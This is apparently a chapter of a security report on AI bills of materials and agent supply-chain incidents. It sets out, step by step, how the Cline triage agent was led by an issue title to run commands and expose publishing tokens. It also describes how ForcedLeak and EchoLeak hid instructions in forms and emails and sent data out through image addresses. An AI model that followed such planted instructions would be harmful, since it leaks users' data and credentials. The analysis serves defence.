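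These elements supplement an ordinary SBOM. CISA's general list of July 2026 has 17 fields, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about each component. All 17 have a counterpart in the G7 list, which applies fields such as version, hash and licence to models.

CISA's list calls for exactly one producer per component, while the G7 list allows a model to have several, because one company may train it and another may adapt it. Listing several producers is more accurate, but a customer who finds a fault then has several companies to contact and no indication of which one will repair it.

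CISA asks an author who leaves a field empty to state whether the information is unknown or withheld, and lets buyers treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data. The G7 list mentions only "unknown". A supplier who follows both documents should keep CISA's distinction, since a model's developer usually knows what data it used and may prefer not to say.

### An inventory for a support assistant

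Suppose a furniture retailer runs a customer-support assistant. The retailer downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 12,000 of its own support conversations. The assistant looks up answers in an index of product manuals and shop policies. It can call one hosted tool, a delivery company's MCP server for tracking parcels. It also has one skill for handling refunds, which includes a short script.

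Four other things shape what the assistant does: a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation), a memory of past conversations with each customer, permission to issue refunds of up to £100, and a rule that an employee must approve anything larger. The retailer now fills in the inventory:

| Part | Information | What the retailer can enter | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
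| Original model | Name, version, producer, licence | Details from the publisher's page | Known |
| Original model | Hash of the weights | A hash that the retailer computes | Known |
| Original model | Training data | Nothing, because the publisher names no datasets | Unknown |
| Fine-tuned model | Hash and parent model | Both, from the retailer's own records | Known |
| Fine-tuning set | Hash, origin, sensitivity | Own support records, with personal data | Known |
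| Document index | Source documents | A dataset used for "context extension" | Known, until somebody edits a document |
| Document index | Embedding model that built it | A separate entry under models | Known |
| Tracking tool | Operator and address | An outside service in the system's data flow | Known |
| Tracking tool | Version and hash of the running code | Nothing, because the code runs at the delivery company | Unknown |
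| Tracking tool | Description that the model reads | | Without a place |
| Refund skill | Script | An ordinary software component | Known |
| Refund skill | Written instructions | | Without a place |
| System prompt | Text or hash | | Without a place |
| Memory | What the assistant stores, and for how long | | Without a place |
| Permissions | The £100 limit | | Without a place |
| Autonomy | Which steps need an employee's approval | | Without a place |
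| Owner | The employee who answers for each part | | Without a place |

The G7 list has no element specifically for this information, although a supplier could fit some of it under other elements. The element for system components allows "other software tools and components", which could include a skill or a prompt, and the element for security controls includes access controls as an example. But one supplier might list its system prompt as a component, another might describe it under security controls, and a third might leave it out. A customer with fifty inventories could not reliably search them for a particular prompt or skill.

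The gaps in the G7 list matter when somebody changes what the assistant may do. Suppose an employee edits the refund skill and raises the limit to £1,000. The weights, datasets and code packages don't change. If the retailer recorded only what the G7 elements specifically cover, it would update the system's version and timestamp, and a reader of the inventory would learn that something had changed but not what.

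The document index belongs in the inventory, but its hash changes whenever somebody corrects a manual. CISA expects a new SBOM for every new version of a product. It concedes that this could overwhelm both the producer and the operator of cloud software, which changes very often, and suggests automated snapshots. The retailer could do the same by hashing the index every night, which would also help it work out later which documents the assistant used on a given day.

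### Recording what an agent may do

The G7 group discussed autonomy and recognised that an entry for how much a system decides by itself could help people judge how much damage a compromise might do, particularly with agents. It left the entry out, noting that countries may deal with the subject differently, including through safety requirements. Those differences would be a good reason not to set a limit on autonomy, but countries would need only a common scale to record how autonomous a system is.

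*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an inventory for agents that refers to the ordinary SBOM for software and adds what the agent is allowed to do. It has fields for the agent's owner, its level of autonomy, each tool's description and permissions, its memory, what its login credentials give access to, and the actions that need a person's approval. It records prompts as hashes, so a supplier can show that a prompt has changed without publishing the text. Nearly everything that did not fit in the retailer's table would fit here, although the format has no separate entry for skills.

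Dutta and Moharir scored their format against older kinds of inventory on 16 capabilities. It received 14 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary SBOM and 1.5 and 2 for two types of AI inventory. However, they chose the capabilities themselves, and 13 of the 16 concern an agent's powers or the records kept about it. The scores therefore confirm that older formats were not designed for agents, but they are little evidence of how well the new format would work in practice.

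Dutta and Moharir's test of changes is more informative. They described 13 open-source agents in the new format and then made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Their program identified all 33, but it only had to compare two versions of a file. They accept that the method depends on accurate declarations. If the retailer's employee raises the refund limit and nobody updates the inventory, the program will not detect the change. Software that compiled the inventory from the agent's actual settings would be more reliable than people filling it in by hand.

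Other researchers have proposed similar inventories with different emphases:

- *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) would require a hash of the system prompt at the moment the agent loads it, with an optional hash of the agent's initial memory. The second hash goes out of date as soon as the agent remembers something new.
- Bhardwaj's inventory for skills records each skill's version, content hash, declared permissions and known problems.
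- *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) makes the case for recording a tool server's descriptions and high-risk inputs as well as its name.
- *AgentFlow* (2026) would record which agent can call which tool and what each tool can reach. This can reveal dangerous combinations, for example when an agent has one tool that reads customer records and another that sends email.

A future version of the G7 list could start with the simplest of these ideas, a hash for each prompt, skill and tool description. Hashes take little work, reveal no secrets and would show that the refund skill had been edited.

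### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 list specifies what to record but not which file format to use. The two widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe models and datasets. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes their core capabilities as comparable and finds that organisations usually choose between them based on their own priorities.

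SPDX gained its AI fields with version 3.0 in April 2024. Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped write them, report that an open working group with 92 participants held 82 meetings and considered 103 possible fields. The group settled on 20 fields for models, five of them compulsory, and 18 for datasets, six of them compulsory. It kept the number of compulsory fields small so that more projects would use the standard. A valid SPDX file can therefore omit most of the items on the G7 list.

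CycloneDX treats a dataset as another component, with its own hashes and references. According to Safronov and colleagues, it also has a detailed way to record known vulnerabilities for each component. They criticise both CycloneDX and SPDX, but they are promoting a rival format, and part of their criticism of SPDX looks mistaken. They write that SPDX has no specific structure for datasets, but Rajbahadur and colleagues describe a full dataset profile covering origin, collection and preprocessing. A stronger objection is that neither format proves that a model's weights came from the listed datasets, so the reader has to trust whoever made the statement, as with a signed model.

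### How complete real inventories are

The best measurement so far is in Erfan, Ryan and Rahman's *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026). They generated CycloneDX inventories for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool they used, also from OWASP, collects what it can from a model's page and files and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54, and no model scored above 69.

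Even 54 is generous. The tool awards 20 of the 100 points for required fields, such as the inventory's serial number and format version. It appears to write these itself, and every model received full marks for them. The fields that would tell a buyer something about the model were much emptier:

| Field | Share of the 97,940 inventories with an entry |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
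| Training settings | 25% |
| A description with real content, not a placeholder | 0.2% |
| Type of autonomy | 0% |

The figure for datasets is much higher than the 7.1% in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, probably because Erfan and colleagues left out models with very few downloads, whose authors have less reason to document them.

Some fields may be empty because the tool missed information that was on the model's page. The tool can fail to extract a model's purpose when the page explains it in ordinary prose, and more than 211 of the pages probably contained a real description. The zero for autonomy is unsurprising, because a downloaded model has no particular level of autonomy until somebody builds it into a product.

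The study measured whether a field had an entry, not whether the entry was correct. With ordinary software, researchers can check both. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes studies that compare a tool's list with the components a project contains, including one that tested seven tools on 50 Rust projects. Nobody can check a list of training datasets this way, because a model's weights contain no record of the files used in training.

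### What to match an inventory against

An inventory becomes useful when someone reports a fault and the inventory's owner can search it for the affected part. This works well for code. In the LiteLLM case, a company could search its SBOMs for the versions named in the advisory. CISA also recommends a type of advisory called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), in which a producer can state that its product contains a flawed component but isn't at risk. Customers can then spend their time on the products that are at risk.

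With models, the result depends on the kind of fault:

| Fault | What the retailer would search for | What a match would tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a code package | Package identifier and version | The product contains the flawed version |
| Malicious code in a model file | Hash of the file | The retailer has that exact file |
| Illegal or poisoned material in a dataset | Name or hash of the dataset | The model may have learned from the material |
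| Harmful behaviour that a model learned in training | Name of the model and of its parents | The retailer's version may behave the same way |
| Hostile change to a hosted tool | Operator and address | The assistant could call the tool, but the retailer must check its logs to see whether it did |

The best reason to keep an AI inventory is to record which datasets each model was trained on. When researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a company with complete inventories could have listed every model it used that had been trained on that dataset, then decided what to do about each one. Companies can trace a dataset this way only for models whose developers name their datasets.

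Learned behaviour is much harder to match. Suppose a researcher reports that the model the retailer fine-tuned gives dangerous advice about assembling a certain kind of shelf. The inventory shows that the retailer's assistant is built on that model. But the fine-tuning may have removed the fault, left it unchanged or made it worse, so the retailer has to test its own version for it. When a company matches a package's version to a reported flaw, by contrast, it often knows which update to install.

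The G7 list has an element for known vulnerabilities, but its example is a link to the provider's own security repository. The retailer would depend on each provider to report faults in its own models. A shared database would need an agreed way to describe a learned fault and to decide which descendants of a model have it. SPDX and CycloneDX don't provide this either. Safronov and colleagues point out that both formats attach vulnerabilities to files, packages or other individual components, without tracing the effect on models trained with those components.

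The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to improve security along the supply chain. It wants companies to connect the inventory to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. That advice is sound for the retailer's code packages, since those tools already exist for them, but the retailer will mostly have to rely on its own tests for its fine-tuned model.

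### Why suppliers do or do not provide one

The fullest account of suppliers' incentives is *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Friedman and Leiserson support AI inventories and explain why few suppliers hand them over. Allan Friedman previously led the US government's work on SBOMs.

Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and their models' ancestry as trade secrets, so this information is often missing for the models that most people use. Some suppliers don't have this information themselves, particularly when someone else cleaned or combined the data before they received it. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record these gaps openly, hoping that customers who see them will ask for more information.

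Another obstacle is that nobody has agreed on the minimum an inventory should contain. Without that, a supplier may pay to collect data that no customer wants, or have to prepare the same facts differently for every buyer. Friedman and Leiserson do not think the G7 list solves this. They complain that it was not built on broad public participation, that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently, and that a list explicitly described as "not mandatory" can hardly serve as a minimum.

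The complaint about vague elements is the strongest of these, because two honest suppliers could describe the same security controls in ways that no program could compare. The complaint that the list is voluntary is weaker, since CISA's general list does not create new requirements either. A voluntary list can become a minimum requirement when buyers or lawmakers refer to it, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to compile an ordinary SBOM.

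The remaining obstacle is that few customers insist on an AI inventory. Still, Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI inventories internally, possibly because it expects the government to ask for them. Security companies have also begun to sell tools that produce them.

The proposed remedy has two stages. Buyers and regulators would first require suppliers to keep an internal record of their models, datasets, software and services, and answer questions about it. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software. Meanwhile, a working group of suppliers, customers and officials would agree on a short list of fields that suppliers can realistically fill in, starting with basics such as names, versions, hashes, licences and suppliers. The proposed model law allows 540 days for an official list and another 180 days to write it into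 government contracts, about two years in total.

The first stage could begin immediately, but customers would not see the record. They would have to rely on the supplier's word that it exists and is good enough, backed by contract law and penalties for false claims. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this weakness and treat the internal record as a step towards inventories that suppliers share. They also warn that even a shared inventory describes what a system is built from and can't fully capture what it is doing at a given moment. For example, the retailer's inventory could correctly list the delivery company's tool without showing what instructions the tool sent to the assistant that morning.

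## Cline, 2026: from an issue title to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant. Developers use it as a code editor extension or as a command-line program, which the company publishes on npm, the JavaScript package registry. The company also ran an AI agent to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on its GitHub page. An inventory of Cline's product would not have listed this agent, because the agent was not part of it. In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of the command-line program, very probably after gaining access through the agent.

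### December to February

Cline's developers added the agent on 21 December 2025. It used Anthropic's Claude and started whenever anyone opened an issue. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that a person could write an issue title that made the agent run commands of their choice. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) lists his attempts to warn the company. On 1 January he filed a private report on GitHub and emailed Cline's security address. He sent another email on 8 January, wrote to the chief executive on X on 18 January, and emailed the security address again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

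Cline also began replacing its publishing credentials, and on 11 February it told Khan that none of the old ones worked any more. But an old npm token still worked, and at 11:26 UTC on 17 February somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, reports that the release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the AI assistant whose skill marketplace had recently been filled with malware. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

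Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads of the bad version. That is roughly Cline's normal traffic, as Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, counts 418,545 downloads in about a month, or some 4,600 every eight hours. As with LiteLLM, some downloads of the bad version were probably automated, so the number of affected machines is unknown. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

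The sources disagree about how dangerous the release was. Likhith warns that OpenClaw could give an attacker lasting access to a machine, because it runs a background service that can execute commands. Plate points out that the release neither installed nor started that service, and calls the attack closer to a prank. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. That rating is fair for what the release did, but an attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords. The flaw also exposed credentials for Cline's editor extension, which had more than five million installations. Cline did replace those credentials on 9 February.

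### How a title could reach the publishing credentials

Khan's attack has five steps:

1. **The agent reads the text.** Cline's workflow, an automated job that GitHub runs, copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt. Khan's test title looked like an error message and asked the agent to install a helper program before continuing.
2. **The agent runs commands.** It had a shell, a tool that can run any command, so it could install the program. Installation ran Khan's code automatically, which gave the agent no chance to inspect it. The agent complied in every test on Khan's copy of the project.
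3. **The attacker alters the build cache.** Workflows save downloaded packages in a cache so that later jobs can reuse them. The sorting workflow shared its cache with the workflow that published a new test version of Cline every night. An attacker could not overwrite the saved files, but could fill the cache until GitHub deleted them, then save altered files under the same names.
4. **The nightly job gives up its credentials.** It loads the altered files, which run the attacker's code in a job that holds the credentials for publishing Cline.
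5. **The attacker publishes a release.** The nightly credentials also worked for normal releases.

Cline had restricted the agent so that it could read the project's code but not change it, and had given it no publishing credentials. Willison (2026) explains how the shared cache provided a way around these restrictions. A review of only the agent's own access to code and credentials would have missed the problem, because the credentials were in a different workflow that relied on files the agent could replace.

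The third step had also recently become easier. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared an overfull cache only once every 24 hours. That month, it began clearing the excess immediately, so an attacker could replace the files within minutes, during a single run of the agent.

### What Cline confirmed, and what others inferred

Cline confirmed that any GitHub user could have tricked the agent into running commands and reached the publishing credentials that way. It also confirmed that somebody used a token that Cline had failed to revoke. Rizwan does not state that the person who published version 2.3.0 got the token through the agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly". Less careful reports include The Hacker News, which describes Khan's chain as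 "exactly what happened", and Krebs on Security (2026), which writes that the attack "began with" a prompt injection.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides the best evidence for the inference. Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. The issue's title closely resembled Khan's tests and contained an instruction for the agent to install a package from the attacker's own copy of Cline's code. The attacker opened the issue from an account whose name resembled that of GitHub's automation service. About five minutes later, the attacker closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

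Khan had separately noticed unusual failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by a tool he had published for altering build caches. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. According to Cline, the OpenVSX credential had already been replaced, but the npm token still worked.

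Together these make it very likely that the token leaked through the agent, but the evidence has gaps. The script that the January issue would have run is gone. The failed jobs suggest that somebody altered the cache, but they aren't evidence that this person obtained a token. Bargury is highly confident that the owner of the January account also published version 2.3.0, but he presents no direct link between the account and the release. The agent stayed open to everyone for 12 days after the January issue, so a second intruder could have used the same route.

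Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward. A day before the attack on Cline, the account had targeted a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. He also found that the attacker had probably copied Khan's method from the public copy of the project that Khan used for testing. The attacker therefore did not get the idea from Khan's article of 9 February.

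### One refusal for each step

The attack depended on five things that Cline allowed, and refusing any one of them would have broken the chain Khan described:

| Step | What Cline allowed | What it could have refused | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the text | Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent | Issues from people without write access to the project | Most of the agent's usefulness |
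| The agent runs commands | A shell, and tools for writing and editing files | All three, leaving the agent to read files and respond to issues | Very little |
| Altered files reach the nightly job | The job reused files from the shared cache | Any cached files in jobs that hold publishing credentials | A few minutes per build |
| The nightly credentials work for normal releases | Both kinds of release used the same package name and publisher | Normal releases made with nightly credentials, by using a separate package and publisher | Some work to set up |
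| The attacker publishes with a stolen token | npm accepted a long-lived token | Releases made with such tokens | Very little |

Removing the shell and the editing tools would have been the best of these, because sorting issues requires neither. A hostile title might still have caused the agent to apply the wrong label, but somebody could easily have corrected that.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also recommends never putting a user's text directly into an agent's prompt, and compares doing so to pasting text into a database command. This helps less than the comparison suggests, because an agent has to read an issue to sort it. The hostile text reaches the model whether the workflow puts it in the prompt or the agent opens it later.

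The last refusal in the table would have made the stolen token useless on 17 February. Likhith reports that earlier releases used trusted publishing, npm's equivalent of the PyPI scheme that LiteLLM adopted after its own attack. According to Plate, the package's records suggest that Cline never disabled publishing with long-lived tokens. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve normal releases, but that rule applied to the workflow, which somebody with a token could bypass. Even so, trusted publishing alone would not stop an intruder whose code is already running inside a publishing job, since that code might use the job's own permission to publish.

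Users could have refused the release too. Version 2.3.0 lacked the provenance that genuine versions carried, so StepSecurity, the firm Likhith writes for, flagged it 14 minutes after publication. An installer that rejected any version without provenance when earlier versions had it would have blocked the release. Plate cautions that people can check provenance by hand only for packages they install directly. The package manager would have to check the hundreds of others that those packages bring in. Waiting two days before installing any new version would also have worked.

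### An unread mailbox and a token that still worked

Cline had a security address and had enabled GitHub's private reporting, but nobody acted on Khan's report for 39 days. The hostile issue appeared on the 27th day. If somebody had read the report in the first three weeks and switched off the agent, the issue would have had no effect. The repair took half an hour, so technical difficulty did not cause the delay. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

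The second failure was in the repair, when Cline deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February and left the exposed one active. The team checked npm's page of tokens for the whole organisation, but the page showed none, even though the exposed token still worked. The next day Khan passed on the anonymous email, which specifically warned that a credential still worked, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything. Snyk's timeline describes this as a second replacement of the credentials, but Cline's correction of 17 February shows that the npm token was still active.

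It would have been more reliable to try the old token and confirm that npm refused it. This check only works if someone knows which token was exposed and can still identify it. Cline now requires staff to test that a credential no longer works, or to match its fingerprint, instead of relying on a management page.

Revoking a credential therefore requires an owner as well as a technical step. The owner should know which account issued the credential, which jobs use it and what it can publish, and should have the authority to cancel it even if that causes a release to fail. At Cline, the account that published version 2.3.0 was called "clinebotorg" and its contact address was a general engineering mailbox. Neither the name nor the address identifies a person who would have known that the token was still active.

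### A list of releases but no list of credentials

Cline kept good records of its releases. After the incident, the company audited every version it had published since 21 December on npm, the JetBrains Marketplace and two registries for the editor extension. It matched each extension release to a tagged version of the source code and to the job that had published it. For npm, it downloaded the published packages and compared them file by file with the source code. It found no unauthorised releases apart from version 2.3.0.

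An earlier audit of 41 npm versions, which Cline described to Khan on 11 February, had also found nothing wrong. That was apparently correct, since the attacker had not published anything yet, but Cline concluded that users did not need to do anything. The audit could establish only that nobody had misused the credentials to publish yet. To find out whether somebody still could, Cline needed a complete list of active credentials, with the account behind each one and what it could publish. An SBOM does not contain such a list, and should not, because customers receive SBOMs.

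Inventories would also have been of limited use to Cline's customers. Like many copies of LiteLLM, the command-line program was on developers' own machines, so it would rarely have appeared in a product's SBOM. An SBOM for Cline 2.3.0 that listed only its declared dependencies would have omitted OpenClaw, which arrived through an installation script. A user who found and removed Cline would still have had to remove OpenClaw separately.

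### Two attacks with different victims

If the attacker got in through the issue title, Cline suffered a prompt injection. The agent read the title because its job was to read what strangers wrote; nobody at the company had installed the title or decided to trust the person who wrote it. Cline could not have pinned or approved the text in advance, but it could choose how much the agent was able to do after reading it.

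Cline's users suffered a supply-chain attack. They installed an official package from a publisher they trusted, and the attack did not require a model on their machines to read the hostile title. They would have been affected in the same way if the token had come from a stolen laptop. Pinning could protect them, but they had no control over the agent's permissions and probably did not know the agent existed.

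Attackers can also compromise a build pipeline without any AI. Snyk compares the Cline case with one from December 2024, when attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow at Ultralytics, a company that makes image-recognition software, and published malicious packages on PyPI. The account used to attack Cline had earlier been used to try something similar on New Relic's test project, where a workflow inserted a branch name into a shell command. Programmers can reliably prevent injection into shell and database commands, but not prompt injection.

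### Agents in other build pipelines

Cline's mistake was not unusual. Khan notes that the security firm Aikido had already described the same misconfiguration publicly. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) presents a tool that traces whether text from issues, comments and proposed code changes can influence what an agent does. The tool reported 519 possible flaws in 13,392 workflows from 10,792 projects, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker could exploit 496 of the flaws under the conditions they assumed.

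That is about one flaw for every 27 workflows. The 23 false alarms show how often the tool's reports were wrong, but they don't show how many flaws it missed, so the true number may be higher. Cline's flaw led to publishing credentials, but the flaws counted here may not, and the study does not show that anyone had attacked these projects. *GitInject* (2026) instead tests prompt injection by running automated workflows.

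The study of 13,392 workflows also covers an attack that removing the shell would not prevent. Some workflows pass an agent's answer to a later step that acts on it. If that step inserts the answer into a command, an attacker may be able to run code even if the agent can only write text. A team that restricts its agent's tools therefore also has to check what the rest of the workflow does with the agent's output.

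## ForcedLeak, 2025: a web form, an allowlist and an expired domain

When a web browser displays an AI agent's answer, it fetches any image the answer contains. On 25 September 2025 the security firm Noma Security published a way to use this to steal customer data, which it named ForcedLeak and rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. The attack worked against Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Companies use Salesforce's software to keep track of their customers. ForcedLeak only required the agent to look up some records and write an answer, whereas the attack on Cline needed an agent that could run commands.

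### How the data could leave

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature gives a company a public form for website visitors or people at a trade fair, and saves each entry as a lead, meaning a possible customer. The Hacker News (2025) describes an attack in five stages:

1. The attacker fills in the form and writes instructions for the agent in the description field.
2. The entry sits in the database until an employee asks the agent to deal with that lead.
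3. The agent reads the entry and follows the attacker's instructions along with the employee's.
4. It looks up information about other leads.
5. It adds an image to its answer and puts the information into the image's web address. The browser requests the image, which sends the information to the attacker's server.

The browser should have refused the last request, because Salesforce's Content Security Policy allowed it to load images only from domains on an allowlist. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) quotes Noma's view that the theft would have been impossible without a way around this policy.

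ForcedLeak was a demonstration by researchers at Noma, who switched on the form, bought the domain and ran the server that received the data. Their report, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a forum as *ForcedLeak*, describes taking the email addresses of sales leads. Noma, which sells protection for AI agents, also warns that an attacker could alter records or reach connected systems, but does not demonstrate either. Salesforce acknowledged the vulnerability in a statement that Martin quotes. Neither company reported that anybody had used it against a customer, so the publisher O'Reilly overstates the case by using ForcedLeak as its main example of production systems "getting hit".

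### Text that the company had asked for

People who installed LiteLLM or a skill from ClawHub had chosen a product with a name, a publisher and usually a version. In ForcedLeak, a stranger typed the text into a web form that the company had provided for the public. The text had no supplier or version, and nobody installed it.

The company could list such entries, since each one was in the database before the agent read it. Noma recommends searching existing leads for unusual instructions. But there is no approved original to compare an entry with, so a hash would confirm only that the text was what the stranger had typed.

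Refusing text by default, except from people the company already knows, would defeat the purpose of the form, which is to find new people. Noma chose the description field because it accepted 42,000 characters, while the fields for names and email addresses accepted 40 or 80. But Noma's final text was only about 400 characters long, no longer than many genuine enquiries, so limiting the field to 500 characters would not have stopped it.

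The problem was harder still in Noma's test because the employee asked the agent to answer the lead's questions and draft a reply, and the attacker's text consisted largely of questions. A question about delivery times has the same form as one about other customers' email addresses, and differs only in whether a stranger is entitled to the answer. Even an agent that perfectly distinguished the employee's words from the lead's would have needed a rule about which questions to answer.

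### An approval that outlasted the registration

The expired domain was a different kind of failure. Salesforce's allowlist approved a domain name, so the approval passed to whoever registered the name next. The same weakness lets attackers take over abandoned Hugging Face accounts and the expired domains of MCP servers.

The domain had Salesforce's name in it, and Martin quotes Noma as saying that Salesforce has "re-secured" it, which suggests that the company once held it. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone at Salesforce was responsible for the domain. If someone was, they neither renewed the registration nor removed the domain from the allowlist.

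An allowlist entry can also become unsafe while the domain's registration is still valid. A project may end while its access remains. Help Net Security's *AI is changing what Salesforce security needs to govern* (2026) describes a scenario from the security firm WithSecure in which a company has discontinued a Salesforce integration but the integration's login credentials still work. The site at an approved domain may also begin to host strangers' files or redirect visitors elsewhere.

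Unnecessary entries stay on an allowlist because they cause no errors, and removing them might break something. Salesforce's policy blocked unknown domains by default, but approved domains stayed approved unless someone removed them.

An inventory with owners and expiry dates would reverse that second default. Suppose a domain's registration runs until 31 March. The inventory lists the employee responsible for it, its purpose and an approval expiry date of 1 March. In February the employee receives a reminder, and can extend the approval only after confirming that the company has renewed the registration and still needs the domain. If the employee has left or ignores the reminder, the domain drops off the allowlist while the company still holds it. Some images may stop loading, but a stranger who registers the domain in April can't use it to get past the allowlist.

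Salesforce could have monitored the domains on its allowlist with little effort. The policy that Noma published had only 22 domain entries, and a small program could look up their registration dates every day. An ordinary SBOM would probably not have helped, because a domain is not software. Noma recommends AI bills of materials that also track an agent's connections to other systems. The G7 list has an element for data flows to outside services, which could include the domain, though a supplier might not count an image host as a service.

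Expiry dates would not have fixed every entry on the allowlist. Another entry covered every address under Amazon's cloud-hosting domain. Amazon is unlikely to let that registration lapse, but anyone can rent space under the domain, so an attacker might not have needed the expired domain. PromptArmor advises Salesforce customers to avoid broad entries that include sites hosting strangers' content. The owner of an entry therefore has to check who can host content at the destination as well as who has registered the domain.

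### EchoLeak and permitted services

Data can also leave through a destination that its owner maintains properly. Aim Security found such a case, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain that the attack began with an email whose instructions got past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter because they looked like an ordinary business request to the recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot about confidential work, Copilot could retrieve the email and the relevant files, follow the email's instructions, and put confidential details into the address of an image.

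Microsoft's policy also blocked images from unknown domains. But it permitted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched web content on a user's behalf, and this service could forward the request to the attacker's server. The service was in use and belonged to Microsoft, so a check of owners and expiry dates would have approved it. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to ask whether the service could forward requests to domains that weren't on the allowlist.

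Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it in June. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. It scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Noma's 9.4 for ForcedLeak is therefore best read as one firm's judgement of a flaw it found itself.

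Blocking outside input is a more practical defence against EchoLeak than against ForcedLeak. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in certain contexts. Copilot then misses some useful information but can still work with the company's own documents. The agent in ForcedLeak handled sales leads, which come from outside the company, so the same restriction would leave it with almost nothing to read.

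OpenAI has tried to replace lists of trusted domains with a check of the complete web address. As Gend describes it, an agent fetches a link automatically only if an independent web index already contains that exact address. An address an attacker has just made up to carry someone's data would not be in the index, so the user gets a warning. The check resembles pinning a package by hash instead of by name. It will also produce warnings about legitimate private links.

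Any such check has to cover the computer that sends the request. In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the research agent would have sent the stolen data from the provider's side, so an allowlist in the user's browser would not have stopped it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that, for the same reason, the leak might not have appeared in the records of the user's browser or the company's own machines.

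### Which half Salesforce closed

Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the expired domain, and on 8 September it began enforcing Trusted URLs, a control that lets Agentforce produce or call only addresses on an approved list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that customers' administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed to that list. Salesforce's alert, quoted by The Hacker News, describes the control as protection "after a successful prompt injection".

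The fix therefore blocked agents from sending data to unlisted addresses but did not block prompt injection. If a company can block only one of them, blocking the outgoing data is the right choice, because ordinary code can compare an address with a list, whereas Salesforce's *Mitigating LLM Risks* accepts that there is "no certain method" to prevent prompt injection. According to its *Security Advisories*, Salesforce had also begun in August to require a person's confirmation before agents took certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. That limits other kinds of damage, but ForcedLeak only needed the agent to look up data and give an answer.

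The fix also means that each customer now has its own list to maintain. Its entries can go out of date just as Salesforce's did. The steps in Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* have an administrator enter a name and an address, but don't mention an owner or an expiry date.

In 2026 researchers found two more ways to get data out of Agentforce, both starting from the same kind of public form. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) credits the first to Capsule Security. That attack sent the data out by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), so a list of trusted web addresses was the wrong defence. The security firm Zenity found the second, SalesBleed, which got around Trusted URLs by using DNS, the system that looks up the server behind a domain name.

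| Flaw | Where the hostile text was | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | An email | A permitted Microsoft service that passed requests on |
| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | A sales form | A permitted domain whose registration had lapsed |
| Capsule Security's finding, April 2026 | A sales form | An email |
| SalesBleed, September 2026 | A sales form | DNS lookups |

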